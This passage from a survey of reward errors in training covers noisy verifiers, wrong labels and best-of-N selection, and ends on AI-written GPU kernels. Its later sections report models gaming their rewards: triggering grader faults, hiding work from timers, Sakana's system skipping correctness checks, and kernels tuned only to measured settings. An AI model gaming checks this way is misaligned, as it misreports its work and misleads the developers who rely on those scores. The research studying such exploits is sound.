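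Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale, not the exact optimum, and here the difference is large. If half of the answers are right, the accuracy of best-of-N peaks at about 74% with around 30 candidates and falls to about 63% by 3,000. The crossover comes later than the formula suggests, because √(2 log n) overstates how far out the largest value lies. The two tails meet at a score of 5, which is four standard deviations above each group's average. Each group exceeds that score about once in 32,000 answers.

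If right answers have the larger spread, accuracy instead approaches 100% as candidates are added, though it may fall at first if wrong answers score higher on average. A wide upper tail in the scores could come from either group, so it is not a bad sign in itself.

Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule for when the right answers are unknown. It fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers. If the other distribution is wider, the rule estimates n* and stops after drawing that many candidates, with a minimum of 32. Which group is right cannot be confirmed from the scores alone, so the rule depends on the grader being better than chance on average.

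### Testing whether the largest rewards fit the tail

The tail comparison requires knowing the tails of both the true rewards and the errors, but a learner sees only the sum of each true reward and its error. It can at least check whether the largest observed rewards fit the pattern of the smaller ones. Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev (2017), in *Trimming the Hill estimator*, note that this looks hopeless at first, because the largest values carry most of the information about a tail and may also be wrong.

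The classic tool is the *Hill estimator*. Sort the rewards from largest to smallest as x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, and average log(x<sub>i</sub>/x<sub>k+1</sub>) over the top k. If the tail falls like t<sup>−α</sup>, the result estimates 1/α. One enormous error can ruin it. The trimmed version ignores the actual size of the top j rewards:

(1/(k−j)) · [ j·log(x<sub>j+1</sub>/x<sub>k+1</sub>) + Σ log(x<sub>i</sub>/x<sub>k+1</sub>) ], with the sum over i from j+1 to k.

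This estimator treats each of the top j rewards as if it equalled the largest remaining one, then divides by k−j instead of k to correct the bias. The actual values of the top j rewards therefore don't affect the estimate. Ignoring the top five of 100 rewards from an exact power law increases the standard error by less than 3%.

In *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers*, Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev (2018) choose j using the ratios between neighbouring rewards, ranked by size. For an exact power law, the i-th largest reward is more than r times the next one with probability r<sup>−iα</sup>. If α = 2, the largest reward is over ten times the second largest in 1% of samples, and the fifth largest is over twice the sixth in only 0.1%. A group of five false rewards can therefore stand out even if no single ratio is very large.

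Their test starts among the smaller of the top k rewards and works upwards, comparing each gap between consecutive rewards with the gaps below it. When it reaches a gap that is implausibly large or small, it marks every reward above that gap as an outlier. It requires neither α nor the number of outliers as input. They set the thresholds so that the test raises a false alarm on clean power-law data 5% of the time. On a data set in which earlier researchers had found six outliers, the test also found six.

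A marked reward may still be true. The test shows only that the top values do not fit the tail formed by the values below them, which a real breakthrough could cause as easily as a fault.

The test can also miss errors whose tail resembles that of the true rewards. If true rewards exceed t with probability t<sup>−2</sup> and errors with probability 0.01·t<sup>−2</sup>, large observed rewards follow almost the same power law as the true ones. About 1% of them are false at every size, and no gap separates the false from the true. In the original example, where the error tail is 0.01·t<sup>−1.5</sup>, the slope of the combined tail changes only gradually, around 10,000. Rewards above 10,000 occur once in 50 million tries, so a sample of a million would probably contain none.

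### When the errors depend on the true reward

Independence makes the calculations simple, but Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. They give an example to show how fragile the good results are. Let V be standard normal, and let the error be normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent, an outcome with an observed reward of t has an average true reward of t/5, which grows without limit. Now remove the error completely whenever V lies outside the range from −1 to 1. The observed reward has become more accurate, and the error still averages zero at every level of V. Yet extreme observed rewards now come almost entirely from outcomes with V between −1 and 1, because only these have errors. The average true reward then approaches 1 instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but outcomes near the top of that range need smaller errors,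 so they dominate.)

The tail comparison assumes that true jackpots and errors occur at fixed rates, but training adds another kind of dependence, because a learner that receives high rewards for exploiting a fault will do so more often. Suppose training makes large errors m times as common without changing the rate of real jackpots. In the original example, the odds that a reward above t is real become 100/(m√t) to one. With m = 10, a reward above 100 is as likely to be false as real, compared with 91% real before training. With m = 1,000, the chance that it is real is only 1%. If training also makes real jackpots m times as common, the odds stay the same as before training.

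Kwa and colleagues describe a simple model of why optimization might favor exploiting faults over improving quality. An AI system can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits a fault and how much false reward each exploit brings. A cap on divergence from the original model limits the combined size of these changes. When the average observed reward is already very high, most of it comes from exploits. Giving up some quality then lowers observed reward only a little, while exploiting the fault less often lowers it a lot. They therefore think quality will probably fall back to roughly its original level.

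An earlier audit's bound on ε applies only to the answers the model gave at the time. After training, the designer needs new checks on the model's current answers, especially those with the highest scores.

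## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Measuring how much true reward a learner loses to errors requires knowing the true rewards, and the simplest way to know them is to generate them in a simulation. Basu and colleagues simulated arms with normal and Pareto rewards, corrupted some of the rewards, and found that HuberUCB performed as their theorem predicts. So did a faster version, which computes Huber's estimate in full only when the number of rounds reaches a power of two and approximates it in between. Everitt and colleagues also used a few simple simulations to illustrate their theorems on faulty states.

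Simulations like these can reveal a mistake in a proof, or constants that are looser than necessary. But they generate errors from the model the theorem assumes, so they can't show whether real errors fit that model. Experiments with language models come closer to testing this, because they can use real tasks and sometimes real errors.

### Language models trained on imperfect checks

Many language models learn to reason by practising on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers can deliberately corrupt a check they trust during training, then score the trained model with the original version.

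Ordinary checks already make many mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects 58 studies of these errors. In one, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Most of these experiments use group-relative training. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often eight or sixteen, and the check scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, usually after dividing each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation.

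Dividing by the standard deviation can create jackpots even when every reward is 0 or 1. If four of eight answers score 1, each of those four is one standard deviation above the average, but if only one answer scores 1, it is 2.6 standard deviations above. A lone success on a hard question therefore has a large effect on the model, whether or not the check was right.

#### How random errors shrink the signal

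Suppose the check accepts a wrong answer with probability FP (the false positive rate) and rejects a right answer with probability FN (the false negative rate), whatever else the answer contains. A right answer then scores 1 − FN on average, and a wrong answer scores FP. The difference between them is

1 − FP − FN,

compared with 1 for a perfect check. Subtracting the group's average doesn't change this difference, so random errors shrink the learning signal by exactly this factor.

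With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, right answers earn an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the gap between them is half what it would be without errors. If the two rates add up to one, right and wrong answers earn the same average reward and the model has nothing to learn from. If they add up to more than one, training favours wrong answers.

The same formula applies to a contamination fraction ε. If coin flips replace a fraction ε of the scores, FP and FN are both ε/2 and the signal is 1 − ε. If errors always reverse the true score, both rates are ε and the signal is 1 − 2ε. This signal reaches zero at ε = 1/2, which is also the highest possible breakdown point.

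*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor, equal to the standard deviation of the true scores divided by that of the observed scores. This factor makes false positives much worse than false negatives on hard questions. The table applies the paper's formula to two checks that both have FP + FN = 0.5.

| Share of right answers | Signal left if FP = 0.5, FN = 0 | Signal left if FP = 0, FN = 0.5 |
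|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 58% |
| 5% | 22% | 70% |
| 1% | 10% | 71% |

False positives do the most damage on questions where a right answer would be a jackpot, because a real success no longer stands out when half of all wrong answers also score 1. If the check instead misses half of the real successes, the rest still stand out.

### Experiments with random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 problems with a group of eight answers per problem, and flipped test results at random. They ran each setting five times and measured the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

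| FP | FN | 1 − FP − FN | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model learned when the signal was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and forgot almost everything when it was slightly negative. It learned something even when trained with a check that rejected 70% of correct answers.

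Rad and colleagues sum up their theory as "rate, not fate". In their mathematical model, any positive signal eventually leads to the same accuracy, and half the signal takes about twice as long. The experiment supports the prediction about the signal's sign, but not yet the one about final accuracy. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when accuracy still differed by several points between settings, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what would have happened later.

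The two settings with a signal of 0.3 also fit the second factor. If every problem had the same 12.8% success rate, the check with only false negatives would leave 52% of the signal and the one with only false positives 23%. The actual gains were 40% and 23%, respectively, of the gain from perfect checks. The comparison is rough because success rates vary a lot between problems. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their finding that errors die out faster in the long run when there are no false negatives. But that finding would favour the check that did worse, and it applies only once the model is nearly always right, which this model was far from being.

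El Mansouri and colleagues, however, prove that under the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, no matter how long it runs. Rad and colleagues' equations give the same result once they include the penalty. The reward pulls the model towards right answers and the penalty pulls it back. Random errors weaken the reward's pull, so the two balance at a lower accuracy.

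How much this lowers accuracy depends heavily on the model. The table shows El Mansouri and colleagues' results on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH.

| Model and task | No errors | FP = 0.1, FN = 0.2 | FP = 0.3, FN = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |
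| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |

The formula does not explain why the same errors lowered one model's accuracy by more than 27 points but barely affected another's. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs left out clipping, a standard limit on how much a single update can change the model. Restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so part of the loss may come from leaving it out.

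El Mansouri and colleagues also propose a correction that subtracts FP from each observed score and divides the result by 1 − FP − FN, which makes the corrected score right on average. In the simpler version of group-relative training, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, subtracting FP changes nothing because the group's average falls by the same amount, so the correction only enlarges every update. This restores the balance between reward and penalty but adds no information about which answers are right.

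The correction still helped in practice. One learned reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. A small Llama model trained on its scores reached 52.5% on GSM8K without the correction and 59.2% with it. On programming tasks, where another reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.5 points. The correction needs estimates of FP and FN, which El Mansouri and colleagues obtained from about 1,500 examples with known answers. Like an upper bound on ε, these rates have to come from information other than the observed rewards.

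### The dispute over wrong labels

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier experiments understated the harm from errors in the labels (the answers in the key). In a well-known example, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose labels were supposedly all wrong. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of what it reached with correct labels.

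The supposedly wrong labels were the model's own answers that disagreed with the original key. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of them and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the automatic comparison failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a program and a GPT-5 judge removed the labels that matched any of these answers. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. In a final sample of 100, they found no mistakes by the judge, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

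With these labels, the same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on problems from two mathematics competitions. A model rewarded simply for putting an answer in the required format, right or wrong, did at least as well as the one trained on these labels. The average drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

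Zhu and Kang tested five newer training algorithms with 50% of the labels wrong, and all five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct labels. One was a correction for noisy scores similar to El Mansouri and colleagues', and it fell short even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

#### Why a wrong label differs from a random error

The correction fails because it assumes that a right answer is equally likely to be rejected on every question. When a question's label is wrong, the right answer is always rejected and one particular wrong answer is always accepted. FN is then 1 for that question, so the signal 1 − FP − FN equals −FP, which is negative if the model ever gives the labelled answer. Averaging over all questions hides this.

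This resembles the faulty shower more than a random glitch, because further attempts at the same question produce the same false reward. The model could also find the false rewards easily in this data set, because the wrong labels were mistakes it already tended to make. Zhu and Kang report that the model earned 149% more reward from the wrong labels than from right ones. Its answers also became less varied, and given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model.

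Labels that were random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. A likely reason is that most groups scored all zeros and the model could learn nothing from them, so it learned only from answers that happened to match the random label. In Zhu and Kang's groups of sixteen, a single match counts as 3.9 standard deviations above the average, so training gave the most weight to these rare, false rewards.

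#### Human mistakes in a real data set

To study the effect of real human mistakes, Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions about databases paired with queries people wrote to answer them. One author corrected each example and a second verified the correction. They found errors in 372 examples (62%). Five models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the originals. The test questions came from a separately corrected set, so mistakes in the test can't explain the difference. However, 62% is far above the error rates that Hampel considered normal, so we can't infer much from this result about a data set with 5% errors.

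#### Who is right

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two sides mostly studied different errors. Random errors mainly slow learning, while wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes steadily lower its accuracy as their share grows. This explains most of the conflict, but random errors also do harm. Plesner and colleagues, whose study Gupta and Joshi cover, found that flipping 10% of individual scores lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Slower learning also produces a worse model when the training budget is fixed.

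At the lower end of Zhu and Kang's range, though, 10% wrong labels lowered performance by 1.5 points, and "destructive" is a strong word for that. At error rates of 5–10%, both sides would expect a loss of a few points, so they differ less than their titles suggest.

One experiment had mixed results. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the scores for 40% of questions, so these errors also depended on the question. A Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Reversed scores may have done less harm than wrong labels because they reward all wrong answers to a question equally, and those answers have little in common, whereas a wrong label keeps rewarding the same answer. With 50% of questions reversed, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower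 learning.

The evidence also depends heavily on one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that it learned from its rewards. Zhu and Kang used the same Qwen model but also tested it on competition problems from after its release.

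### Best-of-N with known answers

Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged, so the effect of errors is easier to isolate. An experimenter can collect a fixed set of answers, score them all, and calculate, for each N, how often the highest-scoring answer is right.

Gui and colleagues first tested their theory on 162 main synthetic settings, with 20,000 sets of candidates in each and N up to 512. In 54 of these settings, the true rewards were spread evenly over a bounded range. As N grew, results eventually got worse in 24 of the 54, kept improving in 20, and levelled off or were inconclusive in 10. With normal errors, a larger N always helped. With Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, results always got worse beyond some N. With 30 degrees of freedom, they kept improving up to 512, the largest N tested, although the theory predicts an eventual decline.

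In 12 further settings, the size of the errors depended on the true reward. When worse answers had larger errors, selection could do worse than a random choice, even if the errors were normally distributed. In one of the failing settings, the score ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time, so a reward model can do well on an ordinary accuracy test and still fail among the highest-scoring answers.

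#### Failures in code

The tests on real reward models were more reassuring. Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 answers per question from four language models, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and Python programming. They paired 13 reward models with each of the five tasks, for a total of 65 pairings. In 59 of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers was right more often than the average answer. All six exceptions were in programming, and four of them showed a clear loss of accuracy.

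| Reward model | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

For the last three, picking an answer at random would have been better than any selection. Large size did not prevent this, since the Nemotron model has 340 billion parameters.

Gui and colleagues then checked whether a designer could have avoided these losses. They used half of the data to measure how good the top-scoring answers were and choose a limit on N, and the other half to test that limit. In the six bad pairings, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points over always using 32 candidates. A softer rule, which spreads the choice over several high-ranking answers, gained the same amount. The quality of the top-scoring answers predicted where a limit would help about as well as ordinary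 ranking accuracy did, so measuring it may not be worth the extra effort for that purpose alone. Both methods need answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

These tests use only 32 answers per question, so they can't rule out rarer errors. The bound given earlier implies that an error affecting one answer in a thousand can change the result of best-of-32 by at most 3.2 points.

#### A failure on MATH-500

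A second test used many more candidates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, and four reward models each scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Only one of the 16 combinations of dataset, reward model and input clearly failed. When Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8) by N = 256.

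The change of format, rather than the missing question, may have caused much of the failure. When Gui and colleagues hid the question but kept the usual chat format, accuracy peaked at N = 96 and then fell by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. Apparently, a small change in how a reward model receives its input can matter more than removing information it seems to need.

Yano and colleagues tested their account of competing tails on synthetic data and on real reward-model scores. They report that both matched their predictions, including that accuracy rises and later falls when wrong answers have the wider spread of scores, and that their stopping rule behaved as expected.

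#### An early look at the tails of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens harder to classify.

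They also searched directly for text that Starling would score highly. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing this text 1% of the time would raise the model's average score by only about 0.02, but would make it diverge from the original model as much as keeping only the best of every 600,000 texts the original writes.

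This suggested that catastrophic Goodhart was unlikely with those models. But Kwa and colleagues looked only at scores, without knowing the true rewards, and samples of this size reveal little about errors rarer than one in ten thousand. Scores alone are not enough, because light tails help little if most of the top-scoring answers are wrong. A 7B Starling model was among the worst in Gui and colleagues' programming test, and across all 65 pairings, the spread of the top scores predicted failures worse than guessing.

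### Errors that a learner seeks out

In the experiments with random errors, the model could not make an error more likely by what it wrote. Some researchers have instead planted errors that a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments of this kind by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks. When the check accepted any answer that contained the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean check. When it accepted any answer that began with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. An error that worked only half of the time did not cause this harm, because the model gained too little from triggering it.

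The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought, multiplied by how often the model used it before training. The initial false positive rate can therefore be a poor guide to the damage, since a trigger that is rare at first can later appear in nearly all answers. In another study, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's answers began with "Thought Process:". False positives that the model couldn't trigger were much less harmful. Weak tests in a set of programming problems raised the reward during training by about 8 points and barely changed accuracy on new problems.

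Planted errors show what happens after a model finds a fault, but not which faults it will find. The experimenter chooses a trigger that the model already uses occasionally, because one it never used would have no effect. A real check may have faults that the model would trigger only once in a million answers. Each run by Rad and colleagues sampled about 164,000 answers, so such a fault would have had a 15% chance of appearing in a given run. In a run with a billion answers, the model would trigger it about a thousand times, and each false success on a hard question would count as a jackpot.

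Chance also affects whether a run collapses. In one experiment with a language-model judge, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. Even if none of ten runs collapses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collapse rate is 26%, and many experiments in this field use far fewer runs.

Gupta and Joshi also cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. They think checkers probably also catch a smaller share of wrong answers as training improves a model, but nobody has measured this directly for checkers that use an answer key.

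The reward treated as true can also be wrong. Shao and colleagues believed all of their labels were wrong, but at least 16% were right. Rad and colleagues treated a finite set of tests as the truth about each program, and they acknowledge that the tests miss some unusual cases. Such errors matter most when a model exploits errors in the training check, because a wrong answer that also passes the trusted check looks like a real success. In one study, models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard.

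Nearly all of these experiments involve short answers to mathematics or programming problems. AI agents that use tools over many steps have more ways to influence their own score, and some can change the program that calculates it. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checks used to score such agents, but no experiments that trained an agent on a faulty check and tracked what it learned.

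## Record speedups in AI-written GPU code, real and false

Most rewards in the experiments above were 0 or 1, but rewards for speed can be enormous. Developers now use language models to write *kernels*, the small programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs) and do most of the computing in AI systems. The model receives a reference program and tries to write a faster one that gives the same results. Its reward is the speedup, which is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. If the reference takes 3 milliseconds and the new program takes 1, the speedup is 3. The speedup grows without limit as the new program's measured time approaches zero, whether the program is really that fast or the timer missed most of the work.

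In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for GPUs. In one task, the reference program multiplied a diagonal matrix (all zeros except on the diagonal) by an ordinary matrix. The model's program instead multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry, and it ran 64 times as fast. This speedup was real, since a little algebra shows that this method gives the same result with far less arithmetic. An early version of the system also reported an 18-fold overall speedup, but this was false because many programs moved work where the timer did not count it.

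Their final results on KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, had a median speedup of 1.42, a mean of 3.12 and a maximum of 120. The fastest program accounts for 15% of the mean.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels. The company said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a common AI programming library, but outsiders who tested them could not confirm this. The news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) covers the announcement and its correction.

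Sakana then published a statement, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. It thanked readers, including the Twitter user main_horse, for finding that the system had cheated. The system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let its programs skip the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, closed many of the loopholes and began revising its paper. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, compared the exploit to marking one's own homework.

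According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary corrected gains were "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which means speedups of 1.1 to 2 times.

Sakana had a correctness check, but the programs being tested could interfere with it, so it failed in the same cases as the score. The outside testers were a trusted second source because the programs could not influence them.

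### False speedups during training

In the early version of CUDA-L1, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) used the timing loophole. If the overall speedup of 18x is a mean and the other 168 programs averaged about 3x, these 82 must have averaged nearly 50x.

Using the median would have reduced the error but not eliminated it. If all 82 false speedups were higher than every true one, the median of the whole set would have been the 74th percentile of the true speedups. The 75th percentile in the final results was 2.25, so the median would have been about 2.2 instead of 1.42.

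Li and colleagues fixed the loophole by making the timer wait for all of the work to finish. They also time each program in a way that resembles median-of-means:

1. Run the program and the reference repeatedly for 30 minutes, in random order.
2. Split the measured speedups into seven blocks and average each block.
3. Take the median of the seven averages.
4. If the result is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, repeat the test on a second GPU of the same type and accept the result only if the two differ by less than 10%.

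This works against random glitches, which Li and colleagues say still caused an occasional huge false speedup. It doesn't help when a program hides work from the timer, because every run gives the same false number.

They therefore added two defences during training. When a reward jumps, a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, checks the code for exploits, using three similar past cases for comparison. It caught more than 60% of the exploits. The system also rescales rewards by their mean and standard deviation, then clips them at 1.5 so that no single program, "whether legitimate or not", dominates training. Li and colleagues justify this limit by saying that a speedup of 1.5 is already significant. But the limit applies after rescaling, so it is 1.5 standard deviations, not a speedup of 1.5.

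With the defences in place, the mean speedup was 3.12. Most of the drop from 18 presumably comes from the corrected timer, but the figures don't separate the effects.

#### False rewards of ordinary size

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, had trouble with small false rewards. In their system, a correct program scores 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one scores 0. A small model they tried often copied the reference program, which earns about 1.3. If all the other answers in its group fail, the copy affects training as much as a lone real success would.

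Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable starting model, which could find honest solutions more often. They also gave zero reward to any program that used PyTorch's ready-made operations. With many attempts per task, the trained model solved 82% of test tasks, compared with 56% for the starting model. The average best speedup, counting failures as 0, rose from 0.53 to 1.10. These figures measure overall performance, so they don't show how many false rewards the new rules prevented.

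#### Clipping and an execution check

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, report rates of exploitation before and after. They cap the rewarded speedup at 3x because this limits the effect of timing errors and current models rarely exceed it on these tasks. They also record which kernels run, and reject any program that runs none of its own kernels.

During training, the share of programs with exploits fell from about 20% to about 3% on the middle level of KernelBench. On the first level it was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, an earlier model. In a test run that kept the cap on speedups but removed the execution check, progress stopped after about 50 training steps, so the cap alone was not enough.

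The cap could discard much of the measured speedup when a model produces larger gains. In CUDA-L1's final results, a quarter of speedups were at most 1.17, half were at most 1.42 and three quarters were at most 2.25. If every speedup above 3 counted as 3, the mean would be at most 1.96, so the cap would remove at least 37% of the average speedup.

### How often gains turn out to be false

GSO is a benchmark that asks models to speed up real software and compares the results with what human experts achieved. Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 judge several times whether each solution was an exploit, with the expert's version for comparison, and took the majority verdict. On average, this detector flagged 30% of a model's solutions as exploits. The ordinary tests caught only about two in five of these, so 18% of all attempts were exploits that passed. For OpenAI's o3, that share reached 30%.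 Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of flagged solutions by hand while tuning the detector, which can reveal false alarms but not exploits it missed.

#### Gains that vanish in a larger program

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop study, reports a much higher rate. The agents tried to speed up kernels for 43 KernelBench tasks over 100 steps, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train whole AI models and measured the speed of training. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster by itself but training was no faster, or failed. On ten programming-contest problems, where the hidden score came from a larger set of test cases, the figure was 46.8%. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the full study as an appendix to *SpecBench*.

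Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking, which is probably too broad. Suppose a kernel accounts for 1% of training time. Making it twice as fast shortens training by only 0.5%, which timing noise can easily hide. Training would appear slower almost half the time, and in those cases they would count a real speedup as reward hacking.

#### Gains that fail in a new setting

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, examined each failure individually. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on Apple chips, with no instructions to exploit anything. In each round, the model proposed a new program, which the system kept if it beat the current best in a few measured settings, such as certain input sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the winner in a setting the search had never used.

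Of 53 programs with a speedup of at least 1.05 in the measured settings, 16 (30%) failed to improve on the starting program in the new one. With so few programs, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 44%. The 16 failures had different causes:

- Nine programs were tuned to the measured settings and slow or no better elsewhere.
- Two gave wrong results in the new setting.
- Three used a strategy that suited only the measured data or sizes.
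- Two were honest improvements that had no room to show a gain in the new setting.

Leaving out the honest cases lowers the rate to 26%. Another four programs passed only after their models had read about the supposedly hidden setting in the task description and written special code for it. Counting them raises the rate to 34%. When Gallego removed these disclosures and repeated the searches, one program reached a speedup of 2.95 in the measured settings but only 0.68 in the hidden one. On another task, speedups of about 20 held up without the disclosure.

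The rates from these studies are hard to compare. Shetty and Jain report a share of all attempts, including failed ones, while Gallego reports a share of apparent successes. The workshop study uses a test that a real improvement can fail.

### Whether larger gains are more often false

Some speedups are so large that they must be false. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how to calculate the largest possible speedup from the hardware's maximum speed. Multiplying two 4096-by-4096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and an Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision used. The multiplication therefore takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. If the reference program takes 0.3 milliseconds, the speedup cannot exceed 2.2, so a reported speedup of 10 must be an error.

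The limit has to be based on the arithmetic the task requires, which may be much less than the reference program performs. Otherwise it could rule out a real speedup, such as the shortcut for diagonal matrices.

For speedups below the hardware limit, the evidence is mixed. The GSO benchmark counts a solution as successful only if it reaches 95% of the human expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain found that exploits became rarer as they tightened this threshold, and concluded that most exploits are crude tricks that gain little speed. At the 95% threshold, 1–5% of attempts were still exploits.

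But the drop in exploits is measured as a share of all attempts, and a tighter threshold also excludes honest solutions. If 3% of attempts meet the threshold through an exploit and 12% meet it honestly, one success in five is still false. So we can't tell from this drop whether a fast solution is more trustworthy than a slow one.

Nine of Gallego's 16 failures had apparent speedups below 1.5, while the largest was 36.5. Five failures had speedups above 5, but at least five programs with speedups that large passed. The failure rate above 5 was therefore at most one half, and could be higher or lower than the overall 30%. Task descriptions had disclosed the new setting for several of those passing programs. The table shows some of the results.

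| Task | Model | Speedup in measured settings | Speedup in new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic lookup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong results |
| Hash chain | Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| Statistical sampling | Opus 4.7 | 10.6 | Wrong results |
| Sorting points into buckets | Opus 4.7 | 8.36 | 1.18 |
| Checking a sum | Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Three-dimensional Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
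| Wave simulation | Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

The bucket program counts as a success because it was still slightly faster in the new setting, but nearly all of its apparent gain had disappeared.

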